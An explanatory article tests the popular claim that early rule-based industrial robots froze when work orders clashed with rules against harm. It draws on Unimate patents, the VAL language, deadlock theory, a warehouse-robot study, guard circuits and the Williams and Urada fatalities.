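# Conflicting instructions and paralysis in early rule-based robots

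## Early industrial robots and what it means for instructions to conflict

An industrial robot is a machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools around a factory. Its owner can reprogram it for a new job without rebuilding it. General Motors put the first one on an assembly line in 1961. According to a common account, the robots of the early decades were liable to freeze when an order to work conflicted with a rule against causing harm, because they could not find a third course of action. This account mixes real machines with fictional robots, and the dates help to separate the two.

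### The stories and the machines

Robots with conflicting instructions appeared first in fiction. Isaac Asimov's "Runaround", published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942, set out three Laws of Robotics for his fictional robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The robot in "Runaround" has an unusually strong Third Law and gets stuck between an order and a danger, which SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* calls "a dilemma of clashing priorities".

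The engineering began twelve years later, in 1954, when the American inventor George Devol filed a patent application for a machine to move articles from place to place. Gasparetto and Scalera's *From the Unimate to the Delta robot* dates the history of industrial robots from this filing. Automatic handling machines of the time mostly ran on cams, shaped pieces of metal that fixed the machine's movements for one job. Devol's patent, *Programmed article transfer*, proposed a general-purpose machine whose movements the user could record, erase and record again. The Henry Ford's *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961* dates the printed patent to 13 June 1961. The patent's example is a machine that moves cartons from pallets to a conveyor belt, and the text does not mention robots in Asimov's sense.

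Devol met Joseph Engelberger, an engineer from the space industry, at a cocktail party in Connecticut in 1956, and their company, Unimation, built the Unimate. The original machine unloaded a die-casting press, which forms metal parts in a mould, at the General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey, according to *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* from The Henry Ford, the museum that owns the machine. Welding, the job people now associate with these arms, came later. Assembly Magazine reports that General Motors used Unimates for spot welding six years after the Trenton installation, while Gasparetto and Scalera date the first welding robots to 1969, at Lordstown, Ohio.

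The Unimate, a robot arm introduced in 1961, had no computer because computers cost too much, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *The Origin of Robot Arm Programming Languages* (2021). It moved through a recorded sequence of positions and made no decisions. The machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron introduced an arm with a microcomputer in 1974. Unimation followed in 1978 with the PUMA, which Brooks describes as the first commercial robot with a programming language. Expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from large stocks of if-then rules, spread through business in the 1980s. They fit the phrase "rule-based" better than other machines of the period, but the well-known ones did not control robot arms. XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980, chose components for customers' orders.

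"Early robots" can mean a hydraulic arm replaying a recording, a computer-controlled arm or a character in a magazine, and something true of one may be false of the others. People did carry ideas between fiction and industry. Wallén (2008), in *The history of the industrial robot*, reports that Engelberger was very fond of Asimov's books. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, repeats a story that Engelberger read *I, Robot* as a teenager, but this cannot be right, because he was born in 1925 and the book came out in 1950. Wallén lists Asimov's laws in her technical history before defining an industrial robot, and adds two more by Stig Moberg, an engineer at ABB Robotics. Moberg's first law requires a robot to follow the path its master specifies, provided that this does not conflict with Asimov's three.

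Moberg's list, which ranks a robot's work order below a rule against harm, does not describe the Trenton machine. Wallén notes that the first robots had no external sensing. An arm that cannot detect a person cannot check whether its next movement will injure one. Television may have led viewers to confuse real robots with fictional ones, though this is a guess. Engelberger and his robots appeared regularly on American shows, where the machines served coffee, and from 1964 fictional robots on television said that something "does not compute" when they met a contradiction.

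### Four premises

The common account packs several claims into one sentence. Spelled out, it needs all of these:

1. The robots held directives about both work and harm.
2. Those directives could conflict while the robot was operating.
3. The conflict caused the stall.
4. The robot could not generate another option.

A *directive* here is anything that specifies what a robot should or should not do, whether a recorded step, an operator's order or a built-in rule. A *constraint* is a directive that forbids certain actions or states, such as moving while a person is within reach. These definitions are deliberately broad: a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a gate counts as a constraint, though it contains nothing like a sentence or a thought. This breadth favours the common account, so if the first premise fails under these definitions, it also fails under narrower ones.

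Some of the premises can be true while others are false. A robot might have conflicting rules about work and harm but be idle because a hose has burst. Another might have no rule about harm and stall because a part is missing. The fourth premise is easy to establish but proves little by itself. A machine that replays a recording cannot invent a new plan, but neither can a washing machine, and a washing machine can stop without any conflict between instructions. The premise supports the account only if the lack of another option is what kept the robot from moving.

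### When directives conflict

"Conflict" needs an exact sense, since in ordinary speech it covers anything from a contradiction to a mild tension. Take the set of actions available to a robot in some situation and call it *A*. Each directive permits some of those actions and rules out the rest, so each picks out a subset of *A*: *P*₁ for the first directive, *P*₂ for the second, and so on. The directives conflict when every one of these subsets has at least one member but their overlap is empty:

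*P*₁ ≠ ∅, *P*₂ ≠ ∅, …, and *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … = ∅.

In words, the robot could comply with any one of the directives, but nothing it can do complies with them all.

Suppose a robot arm on a car assembly line can, at this moment, only weld the near seam or hold still. It has been ordered to weld a seam, so it must weld. But a person is standing by the near seam, and a constraint forbids movement close to people, so it must also hold still. The arm can follow either directive, but only by breaching the other.

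The conflict disappears if the robot has a third action available, welding the far seam, well away from the person. The order permits this because the far seam is a seam, and the constraint permits it too, so the overlap now has one member. Both the order and the constraint are as strict as before. Welding the far seam is a *third option*, a course of action outside the alternatives first considered that satisfies, or better satisfies, the conflicting directives.

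The example depends on two details. First, the order does not name the near seam. If it did, welding the far seam would satisfy the constraint but not the order. Adding options resolves a conflict only if at least one of them falls inside every directive's subset. Second, the far seam must be available to the arm in practice. If the controller has no program for that seam, welding it is not in *A*, even if a bystander can see that the arm could reach it.

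Whether the instructions conflict also depends on the period considered. The arm with one seam faces a conflict over the next five seconds, but it may face none over the next ten minutes. If the order sets no deadline, the arm can comply with every instruction by holding still until the person leaves and then welding. Someone who sees the arm waiting could describe it as paralysed by a contradiction or as carrying out a sensible plan slowly.

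A conflict can also be hard to notice when there are more than two directives. For example, the earlier arm with two seams could have an open clamp at the far seam and a second constraint that forbids welding that seam while the clamp is open.

| Directive | Weld near seam | Weld far seam | Hold still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to weld a seam | permits | permits | forbids |
| Constraint protecting the person | forbids | permits | permits |
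| Constraint on the open clamp | permits | forbids | permits |

For any two of these directives, some action satisfies both, but no action satisfies all three. An engineer who checked the rules in pairs would find no conflict, and the problem would appear only when a person stood in one place while a clamp was open in another. This is one reason the second premise specifies conflict during operation. Directives that look compatible on paper can conflict in a particular situation, while directives that look opposed may never apply at the same time.

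The definition doesn't specify what the robot does when its instructions conflict. Holding still is also an action, and in the two-action example it violates the order. Whether the robot stops, welds or does something stranger depends on whether and how its builders gave one directive priority over another.

### Ways of stalling and reasons for it

A *stall* is any failure to make progress on the task, and "freezing" suggests only one kind. A *halt* is a stop that lasts until a person or an outside signal restarts the machine. A household circuit breaker halts when it trips, because the power stays off until somebody resets it. A *deadlock* is a standstill in which each part of a system waits for another part to act first, like two people at a doorway who each wait for the other to go through. *Dithering* is switching between options so often that none is completed. A shopper who keeps crossing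 between two checkout queues because the other always looks shorter is dithering, and may walk a fair distance without paying for anything. Gizmodo reports that in 14 of 33 trials, a laboratory robot lost so much time dithering between two rescues that it failed at both.

Clarke, whose article examines Asimov's stories as if they were a design proposal, uses "deadlock" for almost any standstill over a decision, including the one in "Runaround". The narrower meaning is more useful for real machines because different standstills have different remedies. A deadlocked system needs one part to go first, a dithering robot needs a reason to stick with a choice, and a halted machine often just needs someone to press a button.

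A robot can stall in any of these ways without conflicting instructions. The simplest other cause is a fault, where the rules permit an action but the robot fails to perform it because a valve has jammed or a wire has broken, and rewriting the rules would not help.

A robot can also get stuck because it lacks an instruction, rather than because its instructions conflict. Clarke discusses a robot in one of Asimov's stories whose owner orders it not to move, speak or listen until it hears its name. No other directive opposes the order, so the robot is right to sit still. But if the owner left for good, a person under the same order would eventually realize that no one was going to call, and would get up. The robot would stay put because it has no directive for that situation.

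Ties are the case most often confused with conflicts. In a tie, the overlap contains two or more options, and none is better than the others. The traditional illustration is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Both bales are permitted and good, so any method of choosing will do, including a coin toss. Clarke recommends that a robot recognise such a standstill and either choose arbitrarily or make a small change, such as moving a short distance, and then reassess. In one of Asimov's later novels, a robot picks unpredictably between equal evils and then follows its choice without question.

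Clarke also recommends a coin toss for a robot that has received contradictory orders of equal force from two people. The toss gets the robot moving, but the robot must disobey one of them because no action satisfies both orders. If the losing order is the one protecting a bystander, the bystander is injured. A designer might therefore build in coin-tossing for ties, where either choice is harmless, but refuse it for conflicts, where any choice violates an order.

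Stalls with different causes can look alike from across the factory floor, so a witness's memory that the robot "froze" does not show whether conflicting instructions were responsible. Gasparetto and Scalera write that robots of the generation they date from 1968 to 1977 could generally report a failure only through indicator lights, and the operator had to trace the cause. To attribute a stall to a conflict, one has to find two conflicting directives and also establish that the arm would have moved if either had been absent and everything else had been the same. If the arm would still have stood there, the conflict did not cause the stall.

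## How a Unimate worked and why it stood still

A Unimate stood still when it was waiting for something its next step depended on. On the drum-controlled machines, this was either the arm reaching its recorded position or a signal from another machine. Neither kind of wait requires a conflict between an order and a rule against harm. The patents describe the controller in enough detail to trace one cycle and see where the machine could stop.

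### Recording and replaying a cycle

The later machines kept a principle from Devol's patent. In the patent, a sensor attached to the part of the machine that carries the load travels along a row of iron strips. Each strip has a different pattern of notches in its edge, so the pattern under the sensor gives the machine's position. A drum holds the patterns for the positions the user wants. The machine moves until the pattern under the sensor matches the one on the drum, then stops or sets off for the next position. Devol warns that overshooting could be disastrous in some jobs, so the machine slows down shortly before the match.

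Sixteen years later, Unimation's arms made the same comparison on five axes at once. *Programmed manipulator apparatus with artificial end-of-program facilities*, a patent Dunne and Munson filed in February 1970, describes an arm that takes hot parts out of a die-casting machine and puts them on a conveyor. Its boom, or main beam, turns about a vertical axis, tilts up and down, and extends in and out. The hand bends and swivels at the wrist. Hydraulic cylinders drive these five movements, and compressed air works the fingers. An encoder on each axis, a pair of geared discs that carry a code, gives the current position as a binary number.

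To teach the arm, an operator drives it to a position with push buttons and then presses a record button. The controller writes 80 binary digits, or bits, onto a magnetic drum. They make up one step of the program:

| Contents of one step | Bits |
|---|---|
| In-out position | 10 |
| Wrist swivel | 10 |
| Up-down position | 11 |
| Wrist bend | 11 |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | 13 |
| Speed, accuracy, hand clamp, end of program, signals to and from other machines, spare | 25 |

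A ten-bit code can distinguish 1,024 positions. *Programmed Manipulator Apparatus* (Dunne, Engelberger and colleagues, 1972) gives the in-out axis a travel of 42 inches. If the code covers the whole travel, one unit is about 0.04 inches, or one millimetre.

The operator then moves the arm to the next position and presses the button again. The drum has 60 magnetic heads along its length, one for each step, and each third of a turn holds a different program, so the drum can hold three programs of up to 60 steps. A technician can also connect them into a single program of 180 steps. The controller records a bit with the last step to mark the end of the program.

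The operator now turns a switch from "teach" to "repeat", and the controller goes through the same routine for every step:

1. It reads the 80 bits of the step from the drum and copies them into a buffer, a small store that holds the current command.
2. On each axis, it compares the position in the buffer with the encoder's reading and works out the direction and size of the error.
3. The errors open hydraulic valves, and the cylinders move the arm so as to reduce them.
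4. While the arm is moving, the controller reads the next step from the drum into a second store, the register.
5. When all five axes match, a circuit produces a "total coincidence" signal, and the controller copies the next step from the register into the buffer.

At the end-of-program bit the controller goes back to the first head, and the cycle repeats until somebody turns the machine off.

The condition for moving on is short enough to write down. Call the recorded position on axis *i* *p*ᵢ and the encoder's reading *x*ᵢ. The controller advances when

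|*p*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *t* for every *i* from 1 to 5,

where *t* is the error that the step allows, which is zero if the arm has to reach the point exactly. Four perfect matches do not make up for a fifth axis that is out of place.

### When an axis does not arrive

Suppose a casting has fallen into the die-casting machine's opening, and the boom jams against it three inches short of the recorded position. The other four axes reach their recorded positions. The in-out error stays at three inches, so the valve stays open and the cylinder keeps pushing. Because one axis does not match, there is no total coincidence, and the buffer keeps the old step. A counter on the control panel, which also advances on total coincidence, keeps showing the same number. Dunne and Munson describe no time limit for a step, so on their account of the cycle, the arm would keep pushing against the casting until the casting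 gave way or somebody intervened.

At this point, the controller's buffer holds the step the arm cannot finish, and its register holds the next one. These instructions do not compete, because only the buffer's contents reach the valves. The next step has no influence on the arm until the current one is complete.

When the arm jams, it has only one directive in force, to reach the recorded position, and no available action satisfies it (*P*₁ = ∅ in the earlier notation). The jam is therefore not a conflict of directives either. Since there is no second rule for an engineer to relax, the remedy is to remove the casting.

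The controller could abandon a program early, but this too depended on the arm reaching its position. In one of Dunne and Munson's arrangements, the arm picks up metal rings on a rod and carries them to a work station. A ring sometimes slips off, so the operator teaches the arm to stop on the way in front of an electrical contact, which a ring pushes open. If there is no ring, the contact stays closed and passes on a signal that sends the drum back to the first step, and the arm fetches another ring. A similar circuit with a heat sensor sends billets that are too cold for a press into a reject chute. The early return still requires total coincidence, however. If the arm jams before it reaches the contact, the controller stays on the current step, whether or not there is a ring on the rod.

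A looser standard of arrival makes such jams less likely to stop the program. Dunne, Engelberger and colleagues wanted the arm to sweep through some points without halting, because stopping at each one wasted time and strained the machinery. Their controller can produce an "artificial coincidence" signal while the arm is still some way from its target, and the arm then curves off towards the next one. If the allowance at that step were four inches, the boom in the example would stop three inches short and the program would carry on with the casting still there. With a loose test of arrival, the arm can continue without any sign of a problem that would have stopped it under a strict test.

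### Signals from other machines

Some of a Unimate's pauses were deliberate. Dunne, Engelberger and colleagues reserve some of the 25 bits that do not record positions for exchanges with other equipment, which engineers call handshakes. An "operate external" bit makes the controller send a signal at a given step, for example to start a press. A "wait external" bit makes it hold the arm at a step until an incoming signal confirms that some other operation has taken place. The waiting half of the handshake is an *interlock*, a signal or circuit that prevents one action until a stated condition holds.

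*Design and Implementation of Flexible Microprocessor Control* (Middleton, 1982) explains why robots needed interlocks. It is a master's thesis on fitting a new controller to a Versatran, another first-generation robot. The Versatran's original controller was even simpler than the Unimate's. A rotating drum with pegs set the delays and the wrist movements, a bank of adjustable resistors set the main positions, and the arm had two speeds. A robot like this could not sense the press it was loading, so engineers put switches on the press and connected them to the robot's controller to keep the arm out of the closing jaws. Middleton adds that interlocks "can only act as a safeguard relating to events which are predictable". For example, a switch that detects whether the press is open would not detect a spanner that a mechanic had left on the die.

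When a Unimate arm waits at an interlock, holding a blank (an unshaped piece of metal) in front of the press, it is carrying out a single conditional instruction on its drum to move on when the signal comes. The wait can look like indecision, and it could be described as a clash between an order to load the press and a rule against entering it, but the drum does not store the order and the rule separately.

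The same is true if the switch on the press has broken and the signal will never come. The arm then stays stopped until somebody repairs the switch or supplies the signal by hand, so the stall is a halt. A manager who needs 500 parts by the evening might say that the production target now conflicts with the interlock. This is correct in the formal sense if the target counts as a directive, but the conflict is then between the factory's requirements, and the robot's controller contains only the interlock.

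A missing signal did not always have to stop the arm. Another patent application that Unimation filed in 1970, by Dunne, Correll and Picard, describes a controller that selects several programs in a fixed order. If signals show that the outside conditions for one program are wrong, the controller skips it until they change, so an arm with several jobs could move on to another. Whether the arm waited or skipped depended on how engineers had set up the equipment. The controller did not compare the importance of the two jobs in either case.

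### Stopping and restarting in VAL

Unimation's *User's Guide to VAL* (1978) introduces the language in which users programmed the company's computer-controlled arms. Users could still teach an arm by recording. Each press of a RECORD button added an instruction with the arm's current joint angles, the opening of the hand and the speed. Computer control also let programs count, test signals and jump from one part to another.

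As the language stood at the beginning of 1979, an arm could come to a stop in several ways:

| Cause | What happens | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|
| WAIT | The program loops until a numbered signal line is on, or until it is off | The signal, or an operator who types PROCEED |
| DELAY | The program waits for a set time of up to 327.67 seconds | The end of that time |
| PAUSE | The program stops and displays a message | An operator who types PROCEED |
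| Error in a movement | The program stops and displays the step at which it did so | An operator who types RETRY or, to go on to the next step, PROCEED |

WAIT has no time limit. If the signal never arrives, the program keeps looping, much as the drum controller would have stayed on the same step. A programmer could build a limit out of other instructions, so an endless wait on a VAL robot was either a choice or an oversight. The program would test the signal line with IFSIG, which jumps to another step if the signal is there. If it is not, the program would wait for a second with DELAY, add one to a counter, and go back to the test. After thirty rounds it could go to a PAUSE with the message that the press had not opened, so the arm would still stop, but someone would know why.

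Movement errors had numbered codes, all of which described geometric problems. Codes 1 to 7 identified a joint that was out of tolerance or that kept the arm from reaching the required position. Code 8 meant that the target was too close to the arm, and code 9 that it was too far away. After clearing an obstruction, the operator could type RETRY to repeat the failed step.

By default, a VAL program waited after each movement until the electronics signalled that all the moving joints had reached their targets. This was a new form of the drum controller's total coincidence. The instruction NONULL turned this check off, so the arm finished its movements in a fixed time and went on to the next instruction, even if it was far from its target. COARSE kept the check but allowed larger errors.

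Two further instructions, REACT and REACTI, monitor a signal line while the arm is doing something else and interrupt the program when the line comes on. REACT lets the current step finish, then jumps to a routine that the programmer has prepared. REACTI cuts off the current instruction and jumps immediately. At the end of the routine, the instruction RETURN 0 goes back to the program and repeats the interrupted step, while RETURN 1 skips it.

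If a sensor in the hand shows that the arm has dropped its load, REACTI lets the arm stop at once, go back to the rack for another part and resume. This is much more flexible than waiting at a step on a drum. But the programmer has to decide beforehand which signal matters, how the arm should respond, and whether the interrupted step is still worth doing afterwards.

### A deadlock at a press

The stalls so far have one stuck or waiting party. A deadlock has at least two, and it can happen even if every switch and valve is working. Take a robot with one gripper that loads and unloads a press, using this program:

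1. Pick up a blank from the rack.
2. Wait in front of the press until a sensor shows that the die, the shaped tool that holds the part, is empty.
3. Put the blank in the die.
4. Withdraw and signal the press to close.
5. Wait until the press has opened again.
6. Take out the finished part.
7. Put it on the conveyor and go back to step 1.

This works as long as the steps run in order. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot after step 4 and the press finishes its stroke. After lunch, someone restarts the program from step 1. The arm picks up a second blank, goes to the press and waits for the die to be empty. The die still contains the finished part from before lunch. Only the robot removes parts, and it cannot remove this one because its gripper is holding the blank.

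In 1971 the computer scientist Edward Coffman and two co-authors set out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock. They were writing about programs that compete for parts of a computer, such as memory or a tape drive, but the conditions also apply to a press, where the two workpieces compete for the gripper and the die.

| Condition | At the press |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one user can have a resource at a time | The gripper and the die each have room for one workpiece |
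| Hold and wait: a user keeps one resource while waiting for another | The blank stays in the gripper while it waits for the die, and the finished part stays in the die while it waits for the gripper |
| No preemption: nothing can take a resource away from its user | The program has no step that puts the blank down anywhere except in the die |
| Circular wait: the users wait for each other in a ring | The blank needs the die, which the finished part occupies, and the finished part needs the gripper, which the blank occupies |

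A deadlock needs all four conditions, so an engineer only has to remove one. A spare table removes the third if the program includes steps that use it. The robot puts the blank on the table, moves the finished part to the conveyor, comes back for the blank and loads it. This fails if the table already has a blank on it.

A second gripper resolves the deadlock. The robot takes out the finished part with the empty gripper and puts in the blank with the full one, which also saves a trip. The program must still avoid filling both grippers with blanks before the robot reaches the press.

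Another solution needs only a few more lines of program. Before it picks up a blank, the robot can check the die and unload any part it finds. The gripper and the die are then never full at the same time, so the second condition no longer holds.

An operator could make things worse by treating this deadlock as an ordinary delay. On a VAL robot, typing PROCEED during a WAIT makes the program skip that instruction. The arm in the example would then go straight to step 3 and push the blank into a die that already holds a part. The safe fix is to remove the finished part by hand. The sensor then detects an empty die, and the program continues.

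This is the closest a Unimate's standing still comes to the common account. The fourth premise, that the robot had no other option, matters here, because the robot would move if it had a place to put the blank and a few program steps for using it. The program's current instruction is to wait, though the situation can also be described as a clash between an instruction to load and a rule against loading a full die. That rule protects a tool and a workpiece, and the robot would be just as stuck if there were no people in the factory.

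### A ring of warehouse robots

In a recent case, a safety rule did cause a deadlock. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding*, studied a warehouse of the Chinese shopping platform Meituan, where 50 robots carry goods from pickup points to delivery points. They designed new traffic rules for the robots and tested them in simulation.

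The floor is a grid of cells, each with room for one robot. By default, the robots travel around fixed loops, always in the same direction. A robot leaves its loop at the exit nearest its destination. A safety rule then checks every move. A neighbouring robot may or may not complete its own next move, so the rule replaces a step forward with a stop if either outcome could lead to a collision.

If four robots on a square of four cells each moved into the cell in front at the same moment, they would rotate around the square without touching. But the safety rule changes all four moves to stops, because it does not rely on any robot getting out of the way in time. The planner plans only one step ahead, and at the next step the robots are in the same cells with the same intended moves, so they stay stopped indefinitely.

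Zhu and colleagues added a search for such rings. The search starts at one robot, moves to the robot in the cell that the first is about to enter, and repeats from there. If it returns to a robot it has already visited, there is a ring. The planner then cancels the exits of any robots that were leaving their loops and sends them back to circling. They can leave later, at another exit or on another round. Zhu and colleagues argue that with this addition every item reaches its destination in a finite number of steps.

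Coffman's conditions apply to the ring cell by cell, because each robot occupies one cell, keeps it while waiting for the next, and cannot be pushed out. But this deadlock also meets the test for a stall caused by conflicting directives, since the work order requires a robot to go forward and the safety rule forbids it. The robots would move without the safety rule, at the risk of a collision, and would keep circling if they had not been instructed to leave their loops. The solution is a third option that satisfies the safety rule immediately and the work order somewhat later.

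This required a fleet of robots, a central planner and a rule about collisions, none of which a single Unimate had. Engineers found the third option and wrote it into the planner in advance. Despite this caution, the simulated warehouse robots needed an average of about 349 time steps for a batch of orders with the best method of assigning deliveries, compared with 416 for the system that Meituan was using.

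### What the controllers held about harm

The first premise of the common account, that early robots held directives about both work and harm, does not fit a drum-controlled Unimate. The 80 bits of each step specified where the arm should go, how fast and how exactly, what the hand should do, and which signals to send or await. No field represented a person or damage, and none gave one step priority over another. A position where somebody was standing would be stored as five numbers, just like a position above the conveyor. Only one step controlled the arm at a time, so there were no competing instructions to rank.

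Under the broad definition, a Unimate could be subject to constraints. A factory could have connected the "wait external" input to a switch on a gate, so that the arm would not start a step until the gate was shut. The drum would still contain only an instruction to wait for a signal, and the controller would respond the same way whether the signal came from a gate or a conveyor. Emergency stops and guards also count as constraints, though they act from outside the recorded program.

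Unimation's engineers did think about harm. Dunne, Engelberger and colleagues point out that if a few digits of a position are lost, the arm could go somewhere completely different and "wreak havoc" with the equipment around it. The engineers reduced this risk by changing how the digits were recorded. In a simpler method, the magnetic signal changes only when a 0 follows a 1 or a 1 follows a 0, so a burst of electrical noise can reverse every digit that comes after it. Unimation's preferred method produces a magnetic change for every digit, in one direction for a 1 and in the other for a 0, so an error in one digit does not spread to the rest. This made the arm less dangerous without giving it any instruction about danger. The passage is about harm to machinery rather than people.

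Engelberger was interested in Asimov and, as Clarke reports, invited him to write the foreword to the manual *Robotics in practice* (Engelberger, Lock and Willis, 1980). The foreword is good evidence of a connection between the two men, but little evidence that Asimov's laws were built into the machines' control circuits.

Middleton's 1982 thesis is more informative because it treats Asimov's laws as serious engineering. Middleton quotes all three, calls them "worthy design standards", and returns to them later in a section on second-generation robots, under the heading of inherent safety. Middleton writes that robots working shoulder to shoulder with people will need inherent safety, and that developing it will be difficult but not impossible. So Middleton, an engineer who wanted robots to follow something like Asimov's laws, described this as a task for the future.

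A research laboratory is a more likely place to find an exception. From October 1978 to December 1980, the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, worked for the Air Force on robots for making aircraft parts, partly to improve their performance and safety through computer control and sensors. A controller with such sensors could well have had a rule about harm. The first premise would then be true of some experimental machines at the end of the period, but that would not show that the rule conflicted with a work order, or that a robot froze as a result.

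A programmer could have given a VAL robot directives about both work and harm in an afternoon, by connecting a pressure-sensitive mat to signal line 5 and writing a REACTI instruction that made the arm back away when somebody stepped on the mat. The directive about harm would take priority because the reaction interrupts the work, so the arm would break off its movement and run the prepared routine instead of freezing between the two directives. If the routine ended with RETURN 0, the arm would then start the interrupted step again, even if the person was still standing on the mat. VAL also cancelled a reaction once it had been triggered, so a second person who stepped on the mat would have had no effect on the arm. To keep the arm from moving when it should have stayed still, the programmer had to add a WAIT until the mat was clear and then switch the reaction on again.

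## Work commands against safety stops

A pressure-mat routine in VAL puts a rule against harm inside the robot's program. Factories usually put such rules in a separate circuit, which can cut the arm's power whatever the program is doing. A person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing a button, while a safeguard, such as a switch on a gate, triggers a *protective stop* when it detects that someone may be in danger. Either stop can bring a work command into conflict with a rule about harm, so these stops are the best place in a factory to look for the paralysis described in the common account.

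### From an open gate to a still arm

Suppose an electric arm inside a fence is carrying a part to a press, and a technician opens the gate. A typical guard circuit works like this:

1. The gate pulls apart the contacts of a switch.
2. This breaks a loop of wire that runs through every gate switch and emergency-stop button around the arm, and the current in the loop stops.
3. Without the current, a magnetic relay lets go, and a spring opens its main contacts.
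4. The motors lose their power. Springs clamp the brakes onto the joints, because the brakes need power to stay off.
5. The controller registers the stop and keeps its place in the program.

Closing the gate restores the loop but should not restart the arm. Someone outside the fence has to check that nobody is inside, press a reset button and then start the program. Some gates also have a magnetic lock that keeps them shut until the machine has stopped, according to JNIOSH's *機械の本質安全化のための安全手段一覧表*, a list of safety devices from Japan's occupational safety institute. A heavy arm may take a second or two to stop, and without the lock a technician could reach it while it is still moving.

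The loop carries current only when nothing is wrong. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare recommends the same principle for machines in general, so that they start when a voltage is applied and stop when it is cut. A broken wire in the loop therefore stops the arm, just as an open gate does. If the gate had to send a current to stop the arm, a broken wire would leave the arm running with the gate open.

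*CAD Directed Automated Part Handling User's Reference Manual* (Proctor and Tanguy, 1988) describes a research workstation with a hydraulic Unimate 2000, a second robot and five emergency-stop boxes wired in series. Pressing the red button on any box stops both robots, the washer, the dryer and the equipment that moves the parts.

The logic of a series circuit is a chain of "ands". If *C* means that the program commands a movement, and each *G* means that one of the contacts is closed, the arm can move only when

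*C* ∧ *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ

is true. One open contact makes the whole expression false, however urgent the job is.

Engineers had practical reasons for keeping this priority out of the program. Users rewrite programs when the product changes, and can delete a safety instruction by mistake each time. The parts that carry out the program can also fail. In *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, a study from the Japanese labour ministry's research institute, Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982) list the problems at one car factory. One arm made movements nobody had taught it, another sprang upwards during normal work, and a robot began moving as soon as it had power, although its interlock conditions were not met. The factory had more than ten such unexpected starts a year, with causes including faulty valves, encoders and circuit boards. A stop instruction that depended on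 the same parts could have failed with them, whereas cutting the power does not depend on the faulty part.

### A conflict settled in advance

When the gate opens, the program's current step allows the arm only to move towards the press, while the guard allows it only to stay still. This is a conflict of directives by the definition used for Unimates and warehouse robots. It also passes the causal test, since the arm would have kept moving without the guard circuit. A guarded arm is therefore close to what the common account describes, provided that a rule built into a relay counts as one the robot holds.

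When the gate opens, the relay cuts the power to every joint, so the arm would stop even if its controller had more actions to choose from. A cleverer controller might find a useful job at the far end of the fenced area, three metres from the technician, but the arm could not do it, because the circuit prevents all movement, including harmless movement.

"Paralysis" also suggests two conflicting instructions, neither of which prevails. In a guard circuit, the stop always overrides the work command within a fraction of a second, because engineers built that strict ranking into the switches before the robot started work. The arm then stays where it is until somebody resets it, but like a tripped circuit breaker, it has halted without being caught between competing instructions.

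### Deaths at Flat Rock and Akashi

Robert Williams and Kenji Urada died in the best-known early robot accidents. A robot that froze whenever its work threatened a person would not have killed either man.

Williams, who was 25, worked at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where an automated system built by Litton stored parts on racks and fetched them. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he died on 26 January 1979. He had gone up to the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report on the trial, puts his death a day earlier. It reports testimony that the system had been giving workers wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, and that someone had asked Williams to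 climb up and get some parts. The vehicles were one-ton carts with mechanical arms, and one of the arms hit him in the head.

A jury awarded Williams's family $10 million against Litton, which settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. According to Levin (1989), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Litton claimed that Ford had agreed to let nobody into the storage area unless the lock-out system, which was meant to protect people inside, was on. Litton alleged that it was off when Williams went in. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that his family claimed the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

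The higher courts were deciding who should pay and did not examine the vehicle's controls. Levin calls the machine "malfunctioning", so a fault may have contributed to its movement. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the vehicle detected Williams or had an instruction that applied to him. It was moving when it hit him. One side said a safeguard was missing and the other said one was switched off, and both explanations imply that the vehicle received no signal that a person was there.

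Urada died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. He was servicing equipment next to a robot after a fault when the robot's arm pressed into his back and ruptured his internal organs, according to Fujimori's review of Japan's rules on robots, *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*. Fujimori cites the death as an example of a common type of accident, in which a worker enters a robot's range to deal with a fault and the robot suddenly resumes normal operation.

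Kawaguchi and colleagues describe an accident that resembles Urada's, without naming the victim. A worker found a fault in a shaving machine served by a robot. He switched off the link between machine and robot, adjusted the machine by hand and switched the link back on. The robot had been waiting behind him, and its arm shot out to full length and crushed him against the machine. If this was Urada, he restarted the robot himself, and it carried out its next step correctly.

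Popular accounts usually say that Urada climbed over a fence. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) lists a Japanese repairman who climbed a safety fence while a robot was operating and died when it pushed him into a grinding machine. It also lists, as a separate death, a worker who reactivated a robot before he was out of its way. Neither entry gives a name, and the two could describe the same accident. In both, the robot moved because it had a work instruction and no signal that a person was in the way.

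The danger in the Japanese accidents came partly from the fact that a waiting robot can look fully stopped. Kawaguchi and colleagues sort robots' stops into seven kinds by cause and single out two as clearly unsafe to approach: waiting for a condition, and holding still at a fixed point as part of the program. In both, the robot is still in automatic mode and can start moving without anyone pressing a start button. The handshake signals that hold a robot at a step also release it. In one case, a worker saw that a loading robot had stopped and climbed onto a conveyor to remove a faulty part. Kawaguchi and colleagues think he tripped a limit switch, which supplied the signal the robot was waiting for. Sato's 1985 analysis of how such accidents happen, *Safety Assessment of Automated Production Systems Using Microelectronics*, includes mistaking a waiting robot for a fully stopped one among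 the errors that put people in danger.

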